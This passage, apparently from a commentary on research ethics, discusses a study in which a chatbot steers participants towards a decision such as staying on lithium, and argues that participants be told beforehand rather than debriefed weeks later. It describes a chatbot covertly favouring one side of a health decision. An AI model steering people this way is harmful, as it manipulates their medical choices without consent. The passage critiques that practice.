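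That kind of debriefing may come too late in a study of high-stakes decisions. Someone who has made peace with staying on lithium could start to doubt the decision if they learn weeks later that the chatbot was steering them towards it. Researchers should tell people before they agree to take part that the chatbot may favour one side, even if the warning reduces the chatbot's effect.
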